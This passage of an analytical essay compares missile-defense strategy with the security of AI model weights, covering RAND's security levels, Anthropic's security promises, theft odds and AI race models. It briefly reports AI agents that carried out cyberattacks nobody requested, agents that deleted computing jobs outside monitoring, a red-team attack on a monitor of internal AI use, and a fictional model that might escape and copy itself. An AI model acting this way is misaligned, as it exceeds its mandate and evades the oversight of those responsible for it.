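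A response in weapons would probably take more than two years to become visible. In a 1982 essay reprinted in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2026), Colin Gray argued that the Soviet military followed its own five-year planning cycle and reacted more to the overall size of the American defense effort than to any one major program. If Russia and China behave similarly, any response to Golden Dome will be hard to separate from their response to everything else the United States is building.

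The best evidence would be a program that either government had started or expanded since January 2025 beyond its previous plans, but outsiders rarely know those plans. If China reaches 1,000 warheads, for example, Golden Dome might account for 200 of them if China had intended to stop at 800, but for none if it had always intended to build 1,000. Outsiders cannot tell from the statements alone which of these was the plan.

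### The case for defending against major powers

Some American analysts think the shield's critics are wrong about the history. Ellis (2025), in *Re-examining National Missile Defense Strategy*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank, argues that the United States deliberately stayed vulnerable to China and Russia in the hope of keeping them calm. According to Trachtenberg (2025), in *Defending America*, the Obama administration expected both countries to become more cooperative. Ellis counters that China instead expanded its arsenal quickly and put more military pressure on its neighbors. Because the expansion was far out of proportion to the small American defense, she concludes that Beijing had other motives, and especially wanted to use nuclear threats to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan.

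This is a serious objection to any simple claim that American interceptors caused the Chinese buildup. Critics can answer that China has to plan for a larger future shield and for an American first strike, but that answer could explain a buildup of almost any size. Ellis's evidence has a similar weakness. China armed while the United States held back, but it might have armed even faster if the United States had built a large shield.

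Ellis thinks it is enough for defenses to make an adversary doubt that its threats will work. She does not expect complete protection, which she compares to protecting the whole country from contagious viruses. Her proposal goes beyond ground-based systems, which she says could never keep up with Russian or Chinese forces by themselves. Rebeccah Heinrichs of the Hudson Institute likewise argues that defenses complicate an attacker's decision and reduce the damage if deterrence fails. Both extend Hoffman's argument that uncertainty deters.

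In a passage Chomsky quotes in *Congressional Budget Office estimates Golden Dome missile defense system could cost*, the CBO says a shield might deter or defeat a small raid by a major power during a regional war, but might also lead the attacker to make the raid larger. For example, if China were considering firing five missiles at American bases as a warning and a shield could stop most of them, it might give up the idea because a larger attack would risk full retaliation, or it might fire 30 instead. The CBO concluded that the strategic effects were unclear because they would "hinge on an adversary's perception" of the defense and on how the adversary chose to respond.

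The physicists' main reply to the supporters is that a shield against nuclear missiles gives decisive protection only when it is almost perfect, but its effects on the arms race "are felt immediately." Frederick Lamb and Grego, who helped lead the physicists' study, have since argued against the program directly in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (2026). The earlier study accepts that people may see value in a limited defense for deterrence or bargaining, and leaves those questions to others.

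Ellis says that China may believe it cares more about Taiwan than the United States does, and that a shield would help Americans resist its threats. But in Powell's model, a partial shield is most dangerous in that situation. Powell was writing about small nuclear states, so his numbers do not carry over to China, but the mechanism might. A shield that made an American president more willing to defend Taiwan, as Ellis wants, would also make a nuclear crisis more likely to continue if China did not back down.

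## What moderate security around model weights stops

The limited missile shield that the United States planned in 2001 could handle a few North Korean missiles but not a full Russian attack. Moderate security around model weights is similar, except that attackers get through by skill and patience rather than numbers. A company can keep out many thieves and still leave its weights within reach of the few governments whose possession of them would matter most.

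### Five levels, set by the attacker

The table shows which attackers each level of RAND's scale should stop, following the definitions that RAND (2024) published.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers attacking targets indiscriminately |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups with higher priorities elsewhere |
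| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state services | Many of the world's intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations such a state cares about most |

The first four definitions describe a system that can "likely thwart" these attackers. The SL5 definition is weaker and requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system would thwart most of them. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could reach SL5 yet and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

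To build the scale, the RAND team interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, including software flaws, compromised suppliers, bribery and armed break-ins. The experts estimated how feasible each one was for each class of attacker. The team then placed each protective measure in the lowest level whose attackers could carry out the attack it counters. Attackers below the SL4 class probably can't carry out eight of the 38 attacks, so a company could take every measure RAND lists for SL3 and still have no defense designed for those eight.

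Moderate security means roughly SL3. At this level a company keeps its weights in a few central systems, lets staff use them only through software that makes copying difficult, requires several people to approve sensitive access, and watches for misuse by insiders. That should stop most criminal groups and many disgruntled employees. But according to RAND, stopping even the routine operations of leading states takes the next level up, and RAND estimates that the top countries can carry out more than 100 such operations a year. A state may still have to use a secret software flaw to get past moderate security, which risks exposing the flaw, and it might prefer to save the flaw for another target.

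The experts RAND consulted agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's highest-priority operation. So "weak against a determined leading state" is RAND's working judgment, which some of these experts would consider too harsh and others too generous.

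A fixed set of defenses can also drop to a lower security level as attackers improve. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers increasingly capable. According to CyberScoop, an Anthropic threat report covering December 2025 to August 2026 found that AI had already removed the skill advantage that state hackers once had over lone criminals. States still have advantages that AI models cannot supply, such as agents who can recruit an employee or enter a building. But a company that earned an SL3 rating based on what criminals could do in 2024 may no longer merit it in 2026.

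### What the developers promise

Outsiders cannot inspect leading AI companies' defenses, so estimates of their security are rough. A newsletter article, attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts frontier companies at broadly SL3.

Anthropic protects its most capable models under a standard called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which promises about this level of security but belongs to a different scale from RAND's. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Opus 4 was the first model it deployed under the standard. Its goal is for weights to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's list of these attackers: activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees, and state programs that attack broadly without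 singling out a target.

In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic also listed the attackers outside the promise:

- state programs that target Anthropic specifically, for instance with new methods of attack or by compromising an insider
- about ten other groups that have a state's resources or backing and can build new attacks on unknown software flaws
- sophisticated insiders, and insiders with lasting access to the systems that process the weights

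The last exclusion is wider than it looks, because a footnote defines sophisticated insiders to include anyone inside the company who can even request temporary access to those systems. RAND's SL3 is supposed to cover insider threats, so on this point Anthropic promises less than SL3 requires, although it may do better in practice.

Anthropic used to promise protection against more kinds of insiders. The company's history of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026) shows that before May 14, 2025, the promise explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insiders. The revision that day excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called the change minor, but it made the standard easier to meet in the same month the company put it into effect.

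Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, kept sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers out of scope. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company said that no frontier developer is currently secure against these attackers. This is Anthropic's view of its competitors, and it does not establish which attackers OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI exclude from their own promises.

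Both reports describe ten controls. One limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, which helps because the weights of a frontier model fill several terabytes. At a limit of 1 megabyte per second, copying out a 2-terabyte model would take about 23 days, which gives the company time to notice if someone is watching. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, and others thought they would hamper legitimate work without stopping thieves. In the August report, Anthropic blacked out its own caveats on six of the ten controls, without identifying the six. The redaction is reasonable because a list of weaknesses would help an attacker, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge how well the controls work.

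Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) set July 1, 2027 as the target for broadly hardening the company's internal systems. By October 2026, Anthropic had built a prototype of a research environment cut off from outside networks, mostly to find out how much it would reduce productivity. The prototype lacked the physical security that a real one would need. In an earlier entry in *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. In the roadmap, it considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. If so, the models most worth stealing could exist before the hardening is finished.

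The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025, is working on SL5, the highest security level. Its participants include decision makers at AI companies, national security officials, chip suppliers and data center operators, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The first draft of its standard came out in March 2026. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. They would keep the weights in small enclaves inside a network with no outside connections, and physically limit how fast data could leave each enclave.

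Some of what this requires does not exist yet. Commercial AI chips are not designed to withstand physical attack, and new hardware protections take years to develop. The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. The draft is mainly meant for a company close to fully automating AI research, and Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Even if the Task Force meets its schedule, SL5 may not be ready before the models it is meant to protect.

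### Ten ways in

It is hard to say how much safer partial security makes a company. RAND warns that different kinds of attack are often independent paths to the weights, so heavy spending against one does not make up for a gap in another. For example, a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed employee.

Suppose that ten independent routes lead to a company's weights, and that each gives an attacker a 10 percent chance of success in a given year. (These numbers are invented.) The chance of theft that year is 65 percent, the same as for the ten attempts in the earlier missile comparison. If the company closes five routes, the chance falls to 41 percent. If it closes eight, it falls to 19 percent.

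Those figures assume that the attacker puts no extra effort into the routes that remain open. A real attacker would move people and money to them, so the table includes two versions of this shift. In the middle column, doubling the effort on a route raises its chance of success from 10 to 15 percent, and five times the effort raises it to 25 percent. In the last column, extra effort is as good as extra independent attempts, so doubling the effort on one route works as well as the original effort on two.

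| Routes still open | Attacker does not adapt | Extra effort helps somewhat | Extra effort helps fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 5 | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| 2 | 19% | 44% | 65% |

The last column, where the company gains nothing until it closes the final route, is an extreme case because most routes probably offer diminishing returns. But risk likely falls by less than a simple count of closed routes suggests, and a defender can't easily tell how much less.

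Attackers who now use methods outside the company's systems may also shift to stealing the weights. According to ai.rud.is's summary of the August report, Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as it closes other ways of getting at a model's abilities. Stricter customer checks and defenses against distillation, for example, make those methods harder to use.

The example also shows why early progress can be discouraging. Even against an attacker who does not adapt, closing the first of the ten routes lowers the chance of theft by only 4 percentage points, from 65 to 61 percent, while closing the ninth lowers it by 9 points, from 19 to 10 percent. Anthropic's roadmap faces some of this difficulty. It describes security as a matter of "the strength of the weakest link," but the company's target for July 2027 is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements, which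 could leave the weakest link unfixed.

A larger problem is that nobody knows how many routes there are. RAND assumed that states have methods unknown to the experts it consulted. Suppose a company closes eight of the ten routes it knows about but has never considered five others. Seven routes remain open, and an attacker who does not adapt has a 52 percent chance of stealing the weights. The company would estimate 19 percent because it would count only the two open routes it knows about.

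The true picture could also be better. A single improvement, such as keeping the weights on fewer machines, may make several routes of attack harder at once. Layers of defense along one route also compound. RAND calls for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer stops half of the attacks that reach it, as in Hoffman's missile example, two layers let through 25 percent of attacks, four let through about 6 percent, and eight about 0.4 percent. But none of these layers protects a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine.

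*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calls for Anthropic to replace its loose description of its goal with a numerical threshold. A number would make the promise easier to check in principle, but it would have to rest on guesses. Even RAND's feasibility scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts disagreed most about the attackers who matter most here.

### How an owner could misjudge its own security

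The most serious source of error is that a company may never learn of a theft. RAND reports that most advanced, persistent intruders, the kind that leading states employ, stay hidden for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Estimates of the danger based on known cases will therefore be too low.

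A year without alarms is weak evidence of safety when detection is poor. Suppose the chance of a theft during the year was 41 percent, and the company would notice only one theft in five. If no alarm sounds, the chance that someone took the weights is still 36 percent. If the company would notice nine thefts in ten, that chance would be below 7 percent. These numbers are invented too, but they show why an owner needs to know how good its detection is before it can be reassured by a year without alarms. Poor detection can also make estimates of the lead unreliable, since a rival may be using a stolen copy in secret.

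Anthropic's known incidents are less serious than a theft of weights, but they show how access can go unnoticed. In April 2026, contractors at data-labeling firms exploited a flaw in an outside platform and gained access to several models, including one that Anthropic had not generally released. According to ai.rud.is, they could reach that model for roughly two weeks, although Anthropic shut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors could use the models but did not get the weights. In another case, an employee's AI agents, running outside the company's monitoring, deleted a large number of computing jobs. The agents were discovered because of the deletion, but a thief who copied a file would leave no such damage.

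Security tests can also mislead a company about which attackers it can resist. Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker that SL5 should stop as the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. A generous test might have ten skilled people attack a company's systems for three months. That is 2.5 person-years of work, compared with 2,000 for an operation that employs 1,000 people for two years. If the testers fail, the company learns that it can probably resist a similar team. Testers also cannot realistically bribe or threaten employees, or spend years placing a recruit on the company's staff.

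Estimates of an attack's cost have a related flaw. RAND points out that states build tools once and use them on many targets, so attacking one more company may cost far less than developing the attack from scratch.

Better testing tends to find more weaknesses. For three weeks in early 2026, a staff member of the evaluation organization METR attacked the system that monitors Anthropic's internal use of AI and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic also built an automated system to attack the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. In all 24 comparisons, it matched or beat the best human entry in the company's bug bounties, and it took a day or two instead of weeks or months. Neither exercise tested defenses against stealing weights, but a company that had relied on the human testers alone would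 have overestimated its filters, and it could easily make the same mistake about the defenses around its weights.

A company can also mistake compliance with a standard for safety. Nevo and colleagues offered their benchmarks as a starting point for security teams and wrote that they were "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime." But the labels are still tempting, because "SL3" is much easier to report to a board than a list of attack routes with uncertain odds. Anthropic says it has tried to align its program broadly with several general industry standards. An audit against such a standard can confirm that certain controls are in place, but not how they would hold up against a foreign intelligence service.

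A control can also be part of a company's written policy without being in operation. Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on traffic from its human feedback contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they would have flagged, so there was no record to reveal the problem. Anthropic later reviewed the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. These filters do not prevent theft, but for eleven months anyone who judged the company by its written policy would have thought they were working.

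*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND study, suggests that outside enforcement would help. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven American compliance regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, industry and cybersecurity. They found more frequent security gaps where a regime had weak leadership, requirements, checks or penalties. They also rated four approaches to AI security by how much security each would achieve. Voluntary self-regulation rated low, and only government-enforced standards rated high. These ratings are judgments about possible policies, not evidence of how secure any particular developer is now. But an enforced standard could worsen overconfidence if officials treated a passed inspection as proof that no state could break in.

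None of this shows that AI companies overrate their security. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes protecting weights from top-tier adversaries as one of the hardest problems in AI security, and Anthropic says it cannot promise to do so. A company could even be too pessimistic if the most capable states have not made stealing its weights a priority.

Overconfidence may be more likely among people who never see the caveats. Anthropic shares the unredacted roadmap with its board and all full-time employees, so the people who decide how much to rely on the company's lead can read about at least some of the weaknesses. Officials in Washington who plan around an American lead may have only the public version.

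## Whether a protected lead makes a developer careful or reckless

Powell found that a partial shield can cause its owner to take more risks. Many people who want better security around model weights expect the opposite. They think security protects a developer's lead, and that a lead lets the developer slow down and make its models safe.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years, after which progress would become extremely fast. A developer one or two years ahead at that point could spend, say, six extra months on alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, while a developer only one or two months ahead could not. If China stole the weights of an automated researcher, it could begin its own burst of progress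 even from far behind, and Aschenbrenner thought both countries would then skip precautions.

This argument depends on security that can stop the most capable states, which Aschenbrenner thought would take years and the government's help to build. He cited a security expert's estimate that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights if they were its top priority. Until such security exists, he thought, developers only had to stay ahead of China's current effort, because he doubted that Beijing yet took the prospect of such powerful AI seriously enough to try its hardest. This partial defense works only if someone notices when China starts trying harder.

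Two of Aschenbrenner's assumptions are out of date. In 2024 he compared the security of leading AI companies to that of an ordinary startup. Anthropic put its ASL-3 standard into effect the following year, so the comparison is now unfair to at least one of them. The standard still does not cover the state attackers he worried about most, however. He also expected American companies to be years ahead by default, with their private models pulling away from openly published ones. By June 2026, at least seven Chinese developers were producing formidable models and releasing them with open weights, according to the think tank report *Red Lines* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, estimated the American lead that month at only six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). A lead of that size would barely cover Aschenbrenner's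 six months of extra research.

He expected a long lead only if American companies kept their research secrets, and he thought they were failing to do so. The short lead therefore does not show that he was wrong about security. Chinese developers may have used stolen methods to catch up, or they may not have needed them.

### A theft with a working alarm

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) turns a similar worry into a month-by-month story. Its fictional American leader, OpenBrain, reaches SL3 in 2026, with its Chinese rival about six months behind. Chinese leaders think their spies can steal the weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. They can take the current model, or wait for a better one and risk being unable to steal it. In early 2027, OpenBrain builds Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic research, and the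 Chinese leaders order the theft. Using an insider's credentials, the thieves copy about 4 percent of the weights from each of some 25 servers and have the whole model in under two hours. The US government has just asked OpenBrain for more security, but too late to prevent the theft.

In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) explains the assumption that moving from SL3 to SL5 takes about 12 months, even with a top-priority government effort. Dean also polled security professionals at workshops and reports a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030.

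The scenario is less pessimistic about detection. One of OpenBrain's AI systems detects the transfer, and the company tells the White House. Dean's supplement allows up to a month for the government to find out. OpenBrain therefore knows its lead has gone, and the race speeds up because both sides know it. If the thieves had stayed hidden, as RAND's experts thought most advanced intruders do, OpenBrain would have carried on as though it were six months ahead.

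The scenario's assumptions about security have been fairly accurate. It assumes SL3, which is roughly where outside estimates put the leading companies in 2026, and a six-month gap, which is close to Sacks's figure. It also has Chinese AI research merging into one national project from mid-2026, which fits less well with seven separate developers publishing their weights. The theft does not occur in the scenario until February 2027.

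### How a lead buys caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical form to the hope that a protected lead will make a developer careful. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. At 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

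Suppose everyone knows that the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it accepts second place, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). It will therefore stay behind as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which rearranges to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses a safety level equal to its gap over the rival divided by the rival's enmity, up to the maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. Widening the gap to 0.6 lowers that chance to 40 percent. If the gap stays at 0.2 but enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.4.

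Both this result and Powell's, which looks like its reverse, follow from the rule that people take a risk when they expect to gain more than they lose. A shield reduces the harm a disaster would do to its owner, so the owner risks more, whereas a lead reduces the benefit of taking risks, so the leader risks less. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader is cautious because the disaster comes from the winner's own AI, and securing the weights doesn't make that disaster less harmful. The leader also wants only to finish first and cannot use its lead to build something more powerful. If it could, or if security reduced the damage from its own mistakes, a protected lead would start to encourage risk, as a shield does.

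Later models relax some of these assumptions. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), two states choose when to deploy a risky technology and how powerful a version to use. Making the technology safer can backfire. For example, both states may hold back the most powerful version if it has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, but deploy it if research cuts the chance to 10 percent. Economists call this risk compensation, and Powell found a similar effect for missile defenses.

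Stafford and colleagues also find that a lead can make the rival reckless even if the leader is careful. A state that is hopelessly behind gives up, but a bitter rival close enough to catch up has a reason to cut corners. In that case, the danger falls if the rival catches up. In their analysis, though, the rival catches up by learning, which also teaches it how to use the technology more safely. A thief may not gain that understanding along with the model, so the finding doesn't imply that theft makes the world safer.

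*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing AI, where the leader can pause and resume. Safety research advances at its own, slower pace, and the danger depends on how far the leader is ahead of it. Under what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the firm that is behind keeps racing, while the leader moves some distance ahead of safety research and then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up.

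Suppose the leader is three months of full-speed work beyond what safety research can handle, and safety research advances at half that speed. If the leader pauses, safety research will catch up in six months. A leader whose rival is eight months behind can finish the pause. If the rival is only four months behind, the rival will catch up four months into the pause, when safety research is still one month of work behind. A rival with stolen weights could catch up almost immediately.

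Fudenberg and Koh find that firms always race when the risk of disaster is low enough, and that perpetual racing is not an equilibrium when the risk is high. For risks in between, either outcome is possible. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead finds that no shared catastrophe is large enough to deter the players. It assumes that the winner gains a sizeable advantage, which makes waiting much less attractive. Whether a leader would use a protected lead to work on safety thus depends partly on how much it thinks it would lose by coming second.

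### When ignorance helps

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can be dangerous. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

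Teams are tempted to gamble when they learn that they are weak or that the race is close, and teams with no information cannot learn either. At the lower level of enmity, full information is safer than partial information, because a team that can see it is well ahead takes fewer risks.

In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, where luck matters less the higher a number they call decisiveness. If one side's score is 0.2 higher, it wins 55 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 98 percent when it is 20. They find that a race is less dangerous when capabilities are public than when they are private, unless the race is highly decisive. States that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close cut safety drastically.

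A leader that discovers a theft learns that the race is close. None of these models includes theft, but Armstrong and colleagues' version is easy to extend. If enmity is 1 and the leader believes the gap is 0.5, when a secret theft has cut it to 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The rival, which knows the true gap, wins by choosing just under 0.4, and the chance of disaster is about 60 percent. If the leader knew about the theft, it would choose 0.1, and the chance would be 90 percent. In this example, the leader's overconfidence makes it lose the race but also makes disaster less likely.

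American scientists made the opposite error when they rushed to build an atomic bomb, partly because they feared that Germany was close to one. As Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

Analysts also disagree about whether a slower race is safer. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents both sides. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem, because fierce competition makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security.

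### Eight months ahead, or none

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader is 8 months ahead of its closest rival and that a theft of its weights would erase the lead. The leader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a theft has happened, but the true chance is 50 percent. It may have mistaken poor detection for good security. It therefore expects a lead of 7.2 months when it should expect 4.

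Now the leader considers spending 6 months testing a new model before using it. By its own estimate, it will be 1.2 months ahead on average when it finishes, but by the correct estimate it will be 2 months behind. Both averages are a little misleading, because the lead is either 8 months or nothing. The leader will finish testing 2 months ahead if nobody else has the weights, or 6 months behind if the rival has them and moves at the leader's usual pace.

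Another developer in the same position might assume that a rival already has its weights, and rush its own development. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen making a similar assumption. Andreessen supposed that China was getting nightly downloads of American AI research and code.

Suppose an untested model has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster and a tested one has a 5 percent chance. A rival with stolen weights skips testing. If the developer and the rival start level and race to finish, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first model finished can cause a disaster.

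| | Tests for 6 months | Sprints |
|---|---|---|
| If there was no theft | Finishes first with a tested model | Finishes first with an untested model |
| If there was a theft | Rival finishes first with an untested model | Either side finishes first with an untested model |
| Chance that the rival finishes first | 50% | 25% |
| Chance of disaster | 12.5% | 20% |

The developer that sprints is less likely to lose the race and more likely to cause a disaster. If there was no theft, it could have taken up to 8 months longer without losing the race.

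Whether a developer does better to test or to sprint depends on its enmity, *e*, which is how much it minds losing. With the payoffs that Armstrong and colleagues use, testing is worth 0.875 − 0.4*e* when the chance of theft is 50 percent, and sprinting is worth 0.8 − 0.2*e*. Testing is better only if enmity is below about 0.38. A developer that wrongly believes the chance is 10 percent prefers to test at any level of enmity, so correcting its mistake could make it reckless.

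Real security would make a developer just as cautious without the mistake. If the true chance of theft were below about 27 percent, testing would be the better choice even for a developer with an enmity of 1. Better detection would also help. If a search that catches nine in ten thefts finds nothing, the chance of theft falls from 50 percent to 9 percent, which is low enough for the developer to test.

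The example probably exaggerates what a thief gains. Security preserves a lead only to the extent that the rival would otherwise close it by theft. Chhabra (2025), testifying in the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up. A rival that depends on the leader's work might also struggle to go much further alone. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. If the rival in the example advanced at half the leader's pace, it would be 3 months ahead after the testing period, a gap the leader might be able to close.

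### Losing the lead while testing

Overconfidence can do harm in this way only if a developer gives up some of its lead for safety. There is some evidence that at least one does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. This is the company's own account, and outsiders would find it hard to measure what it gave up.

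*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Amodei wanted to gain that time through coordination, without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. Anthropic's only unilateral commitment was to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. A developer that slows down when its rivals do keeps its lead, so it has less to lose if it misjudges how long that lead is.

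Some of that danger would return if American companies slowed down together before China agreed to do the same. A Chinese developer with a stolen copy of the best American model could then overtake all of them.

Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. The simplest models predict this, though a company in front also has a commercial reason to want everyone to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX also responded favorably, which is harder to explain if only a comfortable lead makes companies cautious, but they give up little by supporting the proposal publicly. Amodei also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, an effect that models with fixed capabilities leave out.

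No developer is publicly known to have lost its lead because it was testing a model that a rival had secretly copied, though such a theft could easily stay secret.

### Dangerous models that seem contained

A developer that trusts its security might build or use models that it would otherwise consider too dangerous. OpenBrain does something like this in *AI 2027* when it decides not to release Agent-2, partly because the model might be able to escape and copy itself, but uses it for AI research inside the company. Keeping the model in-house makes it seem safe enough to use, even though there are Chinese spies inside the company.

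Anthropic's conduct gives only weak support for this worry. The company has kept building more capable models while saying openly that no frontier developer can keep out the most capable states. Known insecurity did not stop it, so false confidence in its security can hardly be the main reason it went ahead. Brundage's explanation, that competition drives companies to cut corners, fits at least as well. The best case for risk compensation is that Anthropic ties its security standards to how dangerous its models are, so meeting a standard allows it to proceed. But the same rule can hold back a model until security meets the standard, and no public evidence shows that Anthropic or any other developer built a more dangerous model because it overestimated its security.

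Preventing theft of a model is also a different problem from controlling it. Amodei's September essay describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He adds that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. These events show that developers had less control over their models than they should have had, but not that anyone had relied on security against theft to provide that control. Amodei responded by asking for slower development, as a developer should when it learns that its defenses are worse than it thought.

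### Turning down an agreement

A leader that thinks its lead is safe may see little reason to bargain. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a pact in which the side that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, such a pact can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between the two sides. A leader that misjudged the gap could therefore reject a deal that would have worked or offer one that would fail.

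Developers' public statements mostly weigh against this worry. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, with the reservation that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). He did not claim that Anthropic was too far ahead to need a deal. In July, according to IFP, a Washington think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Amodei has since backed coordination with China on AI safety, though he insists on keeping export controls and rejects a full pause.

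But nobody has yet asked these companies to sign anything that would require them to give up their lead. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* describes the task for America and its allies as largely to avoid "squandering our advantage." A company can believe that and still want an agreement that keeps it ahead, though China might be less willing to accept those terms.

Secrecy could make agreement harder even if nobody is overconfident. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that can hide its internal progress for longer can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it has more to gain by breaking an agreement to go slowly. In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, two firms that trust each other too little race until disaster strikes. Developers can protect weights without hiding how capable a model is, and Amodei's outside evaluators could in principle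 report on progress without revealing sensitive information. A developer that cares mainly about its lead may still prefer to hide both the weights and the model's capabilities.

Governments would have to make any agreement with China, so their beliefs about the lead matter at least as much as the companies' do. *The scramble*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines an American president in an emergency meeting asking how large the lead is and whether the United States can slow down without losing it. An inflated answer could make it seem safe to slow down alone, but also unnecessary to give China anything in return for slowing down too.

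There is little sign so far that Washington is overestimating its lead. Sacks's estimate of six to nine months is modest, and officials have begun to talk to China about AI. The White House set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents, and the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to use their September dialogue to discuss slowing down. But no such estimate can account for models China has not shown. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China might well have very good models in private and that it was "arrogant and foolish" for Americans to assume that theirs were the best.

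## Whether rivals who feel shut out would turn to sabotage

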